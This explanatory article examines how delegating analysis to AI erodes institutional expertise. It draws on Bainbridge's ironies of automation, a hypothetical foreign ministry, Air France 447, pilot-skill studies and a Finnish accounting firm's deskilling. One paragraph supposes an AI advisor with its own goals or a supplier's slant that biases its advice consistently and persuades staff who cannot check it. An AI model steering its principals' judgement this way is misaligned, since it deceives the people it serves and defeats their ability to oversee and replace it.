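# Loss of institutional expertise as a barrier to taking work back from AI

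## What does the argument claim?

Institutional expertise is what an organisation can do and judge through its people, their shared routines and their records together. As organisations hand more of their analysis to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, their staff get less practice at it. Some researchers fear that this handover is hard to reverse, because people who can no longer do the work, or tell good work from bad, cannot simply take it back. If so, delegation (handing a task to an automated system while people remain formally responsible for the result) works like a ratchet, easy to extend but impossible, or much slower and harder, to undo.

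The fear is older than modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about the control rooms of process plants. She observed that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, including stepping in when something goes wrong. By then, automation has taken away the daily practice the operator needs to do this well. Later writers call this the irony of automation, or the automation paradox. Many people know it from the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

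### An office of twenty analysts

Suppose a foreign ministry has twenty analysts who assess what other governments will do, such as whether a neighbour will back down over a border or how long a sanctions coalition will hold. Rival states start using AI advisors that produce these assessments in minutes, and the ministry buys one too because its minister does not want to negotiate with week-old assessments. In the first year, every analyst still writes an assessment and compares it with the advisor's. By the fourth year, they edit the advisor's drafts instead. When people retire, the ministry leaves most of their posts empty, and the few new recruits have never written an assessment from scratch.

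Each of these decisions is reasonable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, writing about calculators, satellite navigation and medical diagnosis, called the process "insidious because each step of it makes good local sense". The rivals add to the pressure to delegate. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of delegation, represents this by having each party delegate more as the average party delegates more. The rivals also make it harder to stop, because an office that goes back to week-long assessments has to compete with counterparts that still use the fast ones.

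At the start, the office's analysts could write assessments, check other people's, and teach newcomers to do both. The office could lose these abilities at different times. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) mentions the loss of the ability to perform tasks "or judge them accurately", and treats the threat to apprenticeship as a further problem, because juniors in many fields learn by repeating the narrow tasks that AI takes over first. In the ministry, teaching would probably go first, and nobody would miss it because there would be hardly anyone to teach.

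Much of what the analysts know is not in the files. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People pass it on mainly by working alongside one another. The sociologist Harry Collins saw this among physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. Published descriptions were not enough, and the laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group, so a person can acquire it only by taking part in the group's life. In the ministry this would include knowing which embassy's reports tend to be alarmist, or which colleague to ask before contradicting the defence staff. The archive holds the finished assessments but not the informal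 arguments that led analysts to reject the bad ones.

### The four steps

The argument is a chain of four steps, and evidence could confirm or refute each one separately. Several of the tests depend on unaided performance, which is how well people do the task when the AI system is switched off.

| Step | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused skills fade, and newcomers never learn them. | Staff do worse unaided than they did before the system arrived, and recruits who trained with it do worse than earlier recruits did. | Unaided performance holds steady over years of use, or a little practice is enough to keep it up. |
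| 2. Checking the system's work needs much the same skill as doing it. | People who have stopped doing the task miss errors that practitioners catch. | Reviewers who never did the task, or gave it up long ago, catch as many planted errors as practitioners do. |
| 3. The loss stays hidden while the system works. | Organisations learn of the loss only when the system fails or goes away. | Exams, audits or ordinary supervision reveal the decline while there is still time to act. |
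| 4. Rebuilding takes longer than the institution can manage without the system. | Organisations that try to withdraw give up, or suffer serious harm before their staff are competent again. | Organisations withdraw and get through the gap with temporary help, outside hires or a reduced service. |

Step 1 combines two processes, skill atrophy and failure to learn. Skill atrophy (also called deskilling) is the loss through disuse of a skill that a person or organisation once had. Bainbridge's example is an operator who used to bring a process to a new level smoothly but, after a long spell of only monitoring, overshoots and makes it oscillate. Failure to learn happens to someone who never had the skill because the system did the task from the start. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for practice, since this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether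 it worked. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Natali, Marconi and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2025 review, *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, where they call failure to learn "upskilling inhibition". Their systematic search found 22 articles, of which six drew on interviews and sixteen were reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Such articles record what clinicians and scholars expect to happen to skills, which is much weaker evidence than measurements of the skills themselves.

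The claim about checking is the most open to dispute. Bainbridge gave two reasons for it. A monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which itself takes training. And if the owners put in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see on what basis a human should accept or reject its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told TIME (2026) that AI-assisted programming and diagnosis both depend on the unexamined assumption that a person will be expert enough to spot the error, while AI's shortcuts take away the effort through which people become experts.

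*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), however, raises the possibility that delegating a task reduces a person's practice at it while helping them develop supervisory expertise, which improves as they oversee more work. Natali and colleagues likewise allow that some medical skills may change rather than disappear. How well people can learn to check work they no longer do surely depends on the task. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, even if they couldn't have found it. A forecast that a neighbouring country will back down over a border can't be tested this way. The outcome takes months to emerge, if it ever does, and is hard to separate from the effects of other events. The ministry is therefore close to the worst case for learning to supervise without having done the work.

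Nobody would notice the loss of expertise as it happened. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes apparent only once it is beyond control. She was writing about temperatures and pressures, but the ministry's assessments would likewise keep arriving, well written and on time, even if the people who sign them were losing their expertise. Complacency (checking a system less because it has been reliable so far) and automation bias (accepting an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement) make the problem worse. Bainbridge did not think that paperwork would help, since people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, is quoted in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, as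 saying that deskilling and its consequences "will be visible only in hindsight".

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, takes nearly the opposite view. It ranks deskilling as the most visible of the harms it discusses, because a trainee who used to pass an assessment now does badly on it. Both views can be right, since trainee doctors sit assessments and an analyst with fifteen years in a ministry usually does not. The loss is hidden only where nobody measures unaided performance, and an institution that wanted to know could start measuring it fairly easily.

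The last step compares how long the institution needs to rebuild the skill with how long it can carry on without the system. Trouble comes when rebuilding takes longer than the institution can manage, and switching off the system does not speed up rebuilding. *AI Debris* (2026) uses "capability debris" for the shortage of skilled staff, the lost tacit knowledge and the shaken confidence that remain after an organisation removes a failed AI system. *AI as Teammate* is more hopeful and describes the cure for deskilling as simple in principle, which is to bring back the practice that the system displaced. That remedy suits a doctor who was competent two years ago, but it does much less for a recruit who was never competent and whose would-be teacher has retired. The time needed to rebuild therefore depends heavily on whether the institution can still teach the skill. Formal models differ on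 how absolute the barrier is. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), the human role "cannot be taken back", while in *The enrichment paradox* recovery is possible but extremely slow.

### Why the ratchet needs all four

The ministry cannot simply take work back from the AI advisor because its analysts' skills fade and are slow to rebuild. If the skills did not fade, the ministry could drop the advisor at any time. If they faded but could be rebuilt within a month, it could bring in retired analysts and accept a month of worse work.

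The other two steps explain why the office does not stop using the advisor while stopping is still easy. If the analysts could no longer write assessments but could still judge them well, they would catch the advisor's mistakes. They would then have grounds for correcting it, replacing it with a competitor's product or going back to drafting before the last experienced people left. Similarly, if the ministry made everyone write one unaided assessment a year and had outsiders grade them, the head of the office would see the loss in falling grades well before the skill was gone. If any one of the four steps is missing, using AI still has a drawback, possibly a large one, but a competent manager can weigh and limit it.

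The head of the ministry might see the falling grades and carry on anyway, because the ministry's rivals have not stopped either. So competition, as well as ignorance, can lead an institution to let its expertise decline. But an office that knows what it is losing can pay for practice while it still has people able to teach, which an unaware office has no reason to do. Governments that let their own analytical staff dwindle long before AI advisors existed have faced versions of both situations.

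### From auditors to AI advisors

Bainbridge wrote about individual operators in individual plants. In 1998, the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton extended the idea to whole professions with their theory of technology dominance. Large professional firms had promoted expert systems as a way to cut labour costs and spread scarce knowledge, but had almost entirely abandoned them within about a decade. Arnold and Sutton wanted to explain when professionals rely on such systems and how that reliance affects them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) sets out the theory as eight propositions. Four concern the conditions for reliance, and two concern its immediate effect on decisions. The theory predicts that this effect is good when user and system are matched in expertise, and that when they are not, the risk grows as the user's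 expertise falls. The seventh proposition is that continued use of a decision aid deskills auditors in the area where they use it, and the eighth is that broad, long-term use slows the growth of knowledge in the field itself.

The eighth proposition matters for rebuilding because an institution that has lost a skill can normally hire someone who learned it elsewhere. If every firm in the profession, or every foreign ministry, has delegated the same work, there may be nobody to hire. The 2022 extension adds a prediction about senior staff, whom an institution would expect to rely on in an emergency. It predicts that experts who are allowed to opt out of working through cases with a system they trust will gain at first, then stop taking part, and after long enough without practice will be nearly as exposed to the system's errors as novices. Sutton and colleagues reported that the four propositions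 about reliance had held up well in tests, but that researchers still lacked a good explanation of how the longer-term harm comes about.

Gary Klein, a psychologist known for his work on how experts make decisions, calls this loss the "second singularity". Natali and colleagues explain it as a turning point at which repeated delegation ends in the irreversible loss of professional know-how through disuse. Klein does not treat this outcome as settled, and in *Snapshots of the Mind* (2022) he argues for building machines that make people smarter. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) extends the concern from the professions to humanity as a whole and counts the withering of people's ability to make their own decisions as an existential risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It adds that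 experts also rely on agents too much, especially just outside their own specialism, as when an experienced programmer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language.

### Why being able to withdraw matters

Losing a skill to a machine is often harmless, and sometimes it is intended. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, hold that organisations must let obsolete skills erode to benefit from technology, and that the problem is losing essential ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes, as a rough test, that delegation does no harm when the system is reliable and the displaced skill seldom matters. It also cites an experiment in which neither condition held. People practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then took away without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people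 who had never had the assistant. One short exercise with individuals is weak evidence about institutions over years, but it shows how a dependence can go unnoticed until the help disappears.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) includes among the conditions of healthy delegation that people can "fall back when dependence becomes dangerous". A government's dependence on an AI advisor can become dangerous because the advisor may be mistaken, most likely about unprecedented situations, when a minister most needs a second opinion. To fall back, the ministry needs enough analysts who can write a competent assessment without AI by the end of the week.

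An advisor might also pursue aims of its own, either because its training left it with goals that differ from the ministry's or because its supplier built it to favour the supplier's interests. Its advice would then lean the same way each time and could convince readers with no independent view of the matter, whereas honest mistakes would vary in direction and some would look odd enough to raise questions. An office that suspected a slant but could no longer write its own assessments would have little means of confirming the suspicion and nothing to replace the advisor with.

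## What does Air France 447 show about skills lost to automation?

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had about a minute to take back the work of flying from the autopilot. People who cite the accident as an example of the automation paradox usually say that the pilots had relied on the autopilot for so long that they could no longer fly without it. Whether that is right depends on how well they could fly by hand before the flight, which is much harder to establish than what they did during it.

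The pilots' actions are well documented. Search teams recovered the flight recorders 23 months after the crash, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain left the cockpit for a rest at about 02:02 (all times are UTC), as the plane approached a belt of tropical storms, leaving two copilots. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. His colleague was 37 and had more than twice as many flying hours.

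At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the flight computers had detected that the speed readings no longer agreed. The controls changed from "normal law", in which the computers stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings can no longer hold the plane up, to a form of "alternate law" without that protection.

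The copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls". As the plane began to roll to the right, he moved his sidestick left and right, almost from stop to stop, and pulled the nose up sharply. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon. The plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which at that altitude it could do only by losing speed. At 02:10:16 his colleague said they had lost the speeds and started reading out messages from the warning display. The colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop climbing.

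At 02:10:51 the stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", began to sound continuously. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot flying the plane applied full thrust and raised the nose further. By then the original fault, incorrect speed readings, was nearly over. The left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about 15 seconds into the warning. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall.

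When the captain came back at about 02:11:42, the plane was descending at some 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped, although the plane was still stalled. The computers discard the measurement that triggers the warning when the indicated speed drops below 60 knots, so the warning was silent during the deepest part of the stall. When the copilot flying the plane pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped. The recordings end at 02:14:28, and none of the three pilots had identified the stall by then.

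### What the investigators found

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months, but Air France ran the exercise at low altitude and without the stream of messages that appeared on the night of the accident. The two copilots had never trained at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand. Their stall practice consisted of basic flying lessons and one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, in which they knew the stall warning was coming. Nobody had shown them how much smaller the margin between normal flight and the warning is in cruise.

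BEA also found that surprise played a large role. Simulator exercises follow a script that pilots mostly know, but these two pilots were cruising at night on autopilot when it disconnected. Over the next minute, they failed to understand the situation and stopped working together effectively. Each problem made the other worse until the crew reached what the investigators called "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

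The instruments made this more likely. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message showed this to the crew. The display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and a maximum speed that may have led the crew to think they were at risk of flying too fast. The crossbars that show a pilot where to steer disappeared and reappeared several times, and may have directed him to raise the nose while the stall warning was sounding. The cockpit did not display the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, the one measurement that would have shown clearly whether the plane was stalled.

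The investigators compared seventeen similar losses of airspeed to see whether another crew would have done better. Those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and many also thought the stall warning made no sense. Much of what went wrong on flight 447 was therefore common among airline crews, though the copilot's long, hard pull on the sidestick was not. The manufacturer, the airlines and the authorities had still regarded the risk as under control, because none of the planes in the earlier cases had strayed far from its path.

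### Atrophy, failure to learn or bad instruments?

The best-supported finding about the copilots' skills is that they had never learned to fly an airliner by hand at cruise altitude, because the autopilot normally flies that part of every trip and their training did not make up for it. BEA's list of causes does not include automation eroding a skill the copilots once had. BEA did write that training practices limited pilots' ability "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills", which allows for both skills never learned and skills lost.

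There is some evidence for atrophy as well. In the six months before the crash, the flying copilot had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. His colleague had logged 204 hours, with 11 take-offs and 9 landings, and had taken the controls on the outbound flight partly because he needed a recent landing to keep his qualification. An internal safety review at Air France had found that the piloting abilities of long-haul pilots, and of pilots the airline had trained from scratch, were "sometimes poor", and had described a "notable loss" of general aeronautical knowledge. A loss implies that pilots once had the knowledge, but the review covered the airline's pilots in general, not this crew specifically.

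Of the three pilots, the captain is the most likely to have lost a skill he once had. He had flown many older aircraft, worked as an instructor, and done a simulator exercise on stalls at 33,000 feet when he qualified on the Airbus A300 in 1990, yet he did not recognise this stall. But he entered the cockpit after it had developed, with the warning switching on and off and two colleagues telling him they had tried everything, and BEA thought a diagnosis at that point would have been very difficult for anyone. Showing that his skill had faded would require results from an earlier test and another shortly before the flight, and no such pair of tests exists for any of the three.

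The Air France 447 accident is good evidence that people can fail to learn a task because a machine normally does it, and that a trained crew can fail when its displays are confusing. It is weak evidence that people lose skills they once had. The difference matters for taking work back from AI, because a faded skill is easier to recover than one that was never learned.

### The court cases

French courts have considered the narrower question of whether the companies' failures caused the deaths. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they then appealed, and on 26 November 2025 they asked the appeal court for convictions, as Bir (2026) reported in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009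 plane crash*.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court, so the conviction is not final.

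AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) summarises the accusations, which were largely about training and information. Air France was accused of not training its crews for iced-up probes despite knowing the risk, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently or to ensure that pilots were trained. The main French pilots' union welcomed the ruling and said it would be unacceptable to blame the pilots alone. If the conviction stands, it will support the view that the institutions had failed to provide the missing skill. The courts did not have to decide whether years of automated flying had worn away skills the pilots once had.

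### What pilots keep and what they lose

Experiments can test for fading skills more directly. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, which were scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps remained, had deteriorated significantly. Because the researchers knew how good the pilots had been, they could measure the loss, though it came from complete inactivity and not from years of supervising an autopilot.

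Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in working airline crews. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, each spent about five hours in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away along a published route). They flew all three phases by hand, both with the computer showing them where to steer and from the basic instruments alone. The arrival was the only phase they also flew on autopilot. An experienced 747 pilot sat beside them and carried out orders but offered no help.

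The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments when flying from the basic instruments, against none with the autopilot. The differences in speed and altitude errors at this stage were not statistically significant. The clearest weakness came in the missed approach, a busy few minutes in which the pilots broke the speed limits on 12 of 32 assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised with all the steering aids off.

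Navigation was much worse. When the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it automatically, the pilots had to navigate by older radio beacons. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune the equipment, and fifteen reached the beacon, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven got the location of the missed approach point wrong by two nautical miles or more, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart.

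The researchers also created three instrument failures and secretly disabled the alerts that would normally announce them.

| What failed | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots for whom it had consequences | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter on the pilot's side | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator on the pilot's side | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
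| All airspeed displays | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning | 15 |

The last failure resembles what happened on flight 447. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, and half of them triggered it between four and thirteen times before resolving the problem. But at the first warning, fourteen of them correctly lowered the nose. At least among these pilots, the basic response to a stall had survived many years of automated flying better than the reasoning needed to avoid one.

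These pilots had about six times the flying hours of the man at the controls of flight 447. The scenarios took place around an airport, not in cruise, and people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The results therefore don't show whether these pilots would have lowered the nose at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night.

### How firm is the difference between hands and minds?

Casner and colleagues used a survey to infer that their pilots had become worse at navigating by radio beacon. Every pilot reported thorough initial training, and none reported recent practice. Atrophy is the natural explanation, since the job once required competence with beacons, but the size of the loss is unknown because the study did not measure the pilots' skill twenty years earlier.

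Practice may also account for part of the gap, since eleven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none ever navigated without the computer. But the pilots also coped well with flying from the basic instruments alone, which hardly any of them practised, and the 1971 study found the same difference when nobody had practised anything. Together, the two studies make it likely that well-learned hand skills last longer.

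Hand-flying skills do fade a little, though, and a coarse test will miss it. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) scored how closely 126 airline pilots kept to the ideal path while flying an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school. An earlier study by Ebbatson and colleagues also found some loss, which Casner's group described as "rustiness" that seldom led to operationally important errors.

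Wandering attention may explain the weaker thinking skills. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 6.9% of the time when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they leave it to do the job. But the study had only sixteen pilots and did not manipulate attention. Some pilots may just be less attentive, and so worse at both supervising and navigating, regardless of any effect of the autopilot.

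Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on any of the three failures than other pilots. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures, and the BEA had found much the same about training at Air France.

### The safety record

An obvious objection to worries about lost piloting skills is that flying has become much safer while cockpits have become more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39. These figures already include any accidents caused by lost skills.

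Automation accounts for only part of the improvement, because engines, weather radar, collision warnings, air traffic control and training all got better over the same decades. Still, these numbers are a good reason not to return to the cockpits of the 1960s. Flight 447 also shows the value of automation, since the plane stalled only after it lost the computers' normal protections, which would have limited the effect of the copilot's pull on the stick.

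The record shows that the combination of machine and crew works better than the older combination did, mainly because the autopilot so rarely hands over a hard problem, but it does not show that the pilots' skills are intact. Someone deciding how to train pilots needs to compare automated aircraft whose crews keep practising with automated aircraft whose crews do not, and the overall accident rate can't provide that comparison. The benefit also depends on the machine being reliable at the task, which decades of flights have established for autopilots in ordinary conditions.

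### From the cockpit to the office

The skills that faded most in the simulator are the ones that most resemble office work. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work", and that his team had seen the worrying problems there. An analyst in the foreign ministry described earlier does similar work when she tracks a negotiation, works out what should happen next and notices that one report doesn't fit the others. It is reasonable to expect these abilities to fade faster than, say, her ability to write a clear paragraph, but the evidence is indirect because no one in these studies was analysing anything like a foreign government.

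Pilots also start from a much stronger position than most analysts. Every pilot in Casner's study had learned to fly without the computers before relying on them, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back on that early training. Few offices offer comparable training. A recruit who works with an AI advisor from the start may never develop the skill in the first place, and is then more like the copilot flying Air France 447 at cruise altitude than the veterans in the simulator.

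Other features of the accident do not carry over. The ministry's analysts would rarely have to take over within a minute, so the shock that did so much damage on flight 447 would matter less. They could take a day to think, phone an embassy or ask a retired colleague. But an autopilot makes a loud noise when it disconnects, whereas an AI advisor that has reached the limit of its abilities may keep producing assessments in the same confident style. Nearly all the pilots in the simulator noticed that something was wrong even with the alerts disabled, because the false reading conflicted with other things they could see. A ministry that gets most of its information from one advisor has less to check it against.

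Aviation also collects far more evidence about its people than an ordinary office does, through flight recorders, compulsory simulator checks, and standards precise enough to show that a pilot was 300 feet too high. Yet the signs of weakness before June 2009 led to little action. Official inspectors made about 80 checks a year on Air France's 350,000 flights, and their in-flight inspections had led to no specific comments to the airline. BEA noted that crews under inspection know what the inspector expects and generally manage to provide it. Reports of iced-up probes had led the industry to examine the equipment, and Air France fitted the first improved set on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The same incidents showed that crews were not using the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but nobody had followed that up.

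## How can an organisation forget a task without noticing?

Airlines test their pilots in simulators, which gives them some chance of finding out what the pilots can no longer do. Most offices have no similar test. After 2015, managers at a Finnish accounting firm withdrew a program that had handled a difficult part of the accounts for years, and only then did the firm discover that its accountants could not do the work without it.

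The researchers who studied the firm also discovered the problem by chance. Esko Penttinen of Aalto University told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*, that someone at the firm had mentioned it in passing during an interview. He added that organisations are usually reluctant to share their failures, so the small number of published cases is poor evidence that such losses are rare.

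*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave the first account, based on 18 interviews. A longer article by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) drew on 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom thirteen were at the firm, two at the company that sold the program and one at the national association of accounting firms. The staff names are pseudonyms.

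### A tedious job and a reliable program

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment. Its work includes fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how the value of buildings, vehicles and machines falls over time. This is unusually awkward in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same machine differently. If a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 in the first year under its own plan but €25,000 for tax, an accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, and do the same for every asset every year. If nobody does, the two sets of figures stop matching, and after a few years it is hard to trace why. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the job mainly by doing it.

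The program took over nearly all of this. Accountants typed in the purchase price and the depreciation method, and it calculated the entries and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. The report included answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed, told users why, and ran training sessions. Users could also press a key to see how the program had calculated a figure.

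As a precaution, the firm's managers made one accountant the "key user", who went to outside training and then taught the others.

### Why nobody noticed

The accountants had good reason to trust the program. Before they began using it, they routinely had to answer questions from the tax office. Afterwards the questions almost stopped, and the auditors had no complaints either.

As their trust grew, the accountants paid less attention. They rarely opened the explanations, because they saw little practical use in them. Amy, who had joined the department at about the same time as the program, often tuned out in training sessions, since the program would handle any change in the law. The accountants also stopped checking the reports before they sent them to the tax office. When the office asked a question, Mary pasted in the program's suggested answer without much thought. The researchers could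 not establish when each of these habits lapsed.

The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, and in extreme cases an accountant can go to prison for misconduct in tax reporting. Even so, they stopped checking a program that was always right. Leaving a person formally in charge of a task is evidently not enough to preserve their ability to do it.

The managers were no better placed to see the problem, because the reports were correct and the accountants had more time for other work. They only encouraged accountants other than the key user to attend outside training, and they never assessed anyone's skill in fixed-asset work. Carol, who ran the centre, knew the work well and was surprised to find after the switch that her staff did not. When she asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, a question a manager could have asked in any earlier year, the employee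 said they came from the program's report.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this "latent deskilling", meaning a loss that has no visible effect until someone needs the skill.

### The entries nobody made

In 2015, senior managers decided to replace several accounting programs with a single system. They did not realise how much of the fixed-asset work the old program did, and the new system had no equivalent functions. The accountants asked for features, but they could not give a full list because they did not know everything the old program did. One of them remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided to leave out, which was the function that recorded the yearly differences between the accounts and the tax figures.

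For a while, nobody recorded the entries. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. According to the 2018 paper, the entries had been missing for two years, though one accountant remembered noticing after one. The key user, unhappy about the decision to drop the program, had left soon after that decision, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing entries and produced correct tax reports.

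Amy said of the missing entries that "we kind of didn't even know" the program had been making them. This is more serious than forgetting how to do something, because an accountant who has forgotten how to make an entry can look it up or ask a colleague, but one who doesn't know the entry exists has no reason to. Similarly, the foreign ministry's AI advisor might routinely discount reports from an embassy that tends to be alarmist, without any analyst knowing. If the ministry withdrew the advisor, the analysts would write assessments that looked complete but lacked this step, and there would be no equivalent of the tax office to point out the mistake.

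### How relying on the program feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the firm's experience with a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows show which things increase or decrease others. Some arrows form balancing loops, which counteract a change as a thermostat does, and others form reinforcing loops, which amplify it. They adapted a pattern called "shifting the burden" from the management writer Peter Senge. In his example, a person who is short of energy drinks coffee, which works sooner than better sleep or more exercise and leaves the person with less reason to try either.

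The burden at the firm was the difficulty of fixed-asset work, and two balancing loops could reduce it. Suppose an accountant's client scraps a turbine, which seldom happens. In what the researchers call the mindfulness loop, she reads the tax rules, works through the calculation and checks the result. This takes her an afternoon, but she learns from it, and the next scrapped turbine takes an hour. In the reliance loop, she enters the turbine's details into the program and has a finished form within minutes. The next turbine will take minutes too, but she will know no more about the subject than before.

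The reinforcing loop begins when the program gets the form right and the accountant, seeing no cause for concern, stops looking at how it reached its figures. Her knowledge fades and falls behind the law, which changes often. Doing the form for a scrapped turbine by hand would now take her two days instead of an afternoon, which gives her even more reason to use the program next time. She doesn't notice that she has become slower because she no longer does the work by hand.

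Managers are part of a second reinforcing loop. The time the accountants save improves the firm's results, so the managers see no problem and do not insist on training. The accountants then become even less attentive to the work. The researchers think outside pressure could interrupt this loop in professions with strict standards, such as medicine, but it did not at this firm.

The diagram also implies that explanations may not keep users of AI alert. They can teach a user who reads them, but they also make people more willing to rely on a program. At the firm, the accountants found it reassuring that an explanation was always available, but hardly ever looked at one.

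The researchers drew the diagram to fit this firm, so the firm's experience can't also be used to test it. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies found the diagram clear and recognised the problem, but this is a weak check because people readily agree with a plausible story about their own trade. The diagram gives reasons for skills to decline while a program works well, but it contains no numbers, so it can't show how fast they decline or whether there is a point of no return. The mathematical models discussed later take up those questions.

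### Getting the skill back

The accountants pleaded for automatic fixed-asset functions in the new system. The managers refused at first because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves. The accountants had to relearn the work, which their team leader, John, remembered as "really excruciating times".

They could still open old client files in an offline version of the old program, so they began by extracting its spreadsheets to work out how it had done the calculations. This was enough for some of the simpler cases. They also studied the law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote manuals of their own. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce, which were now compulsory. For the hardest cases, it bought consultancy from the vendor. Sue, who had mostly done basic accounting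 with some fixed-asset work on the side, now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

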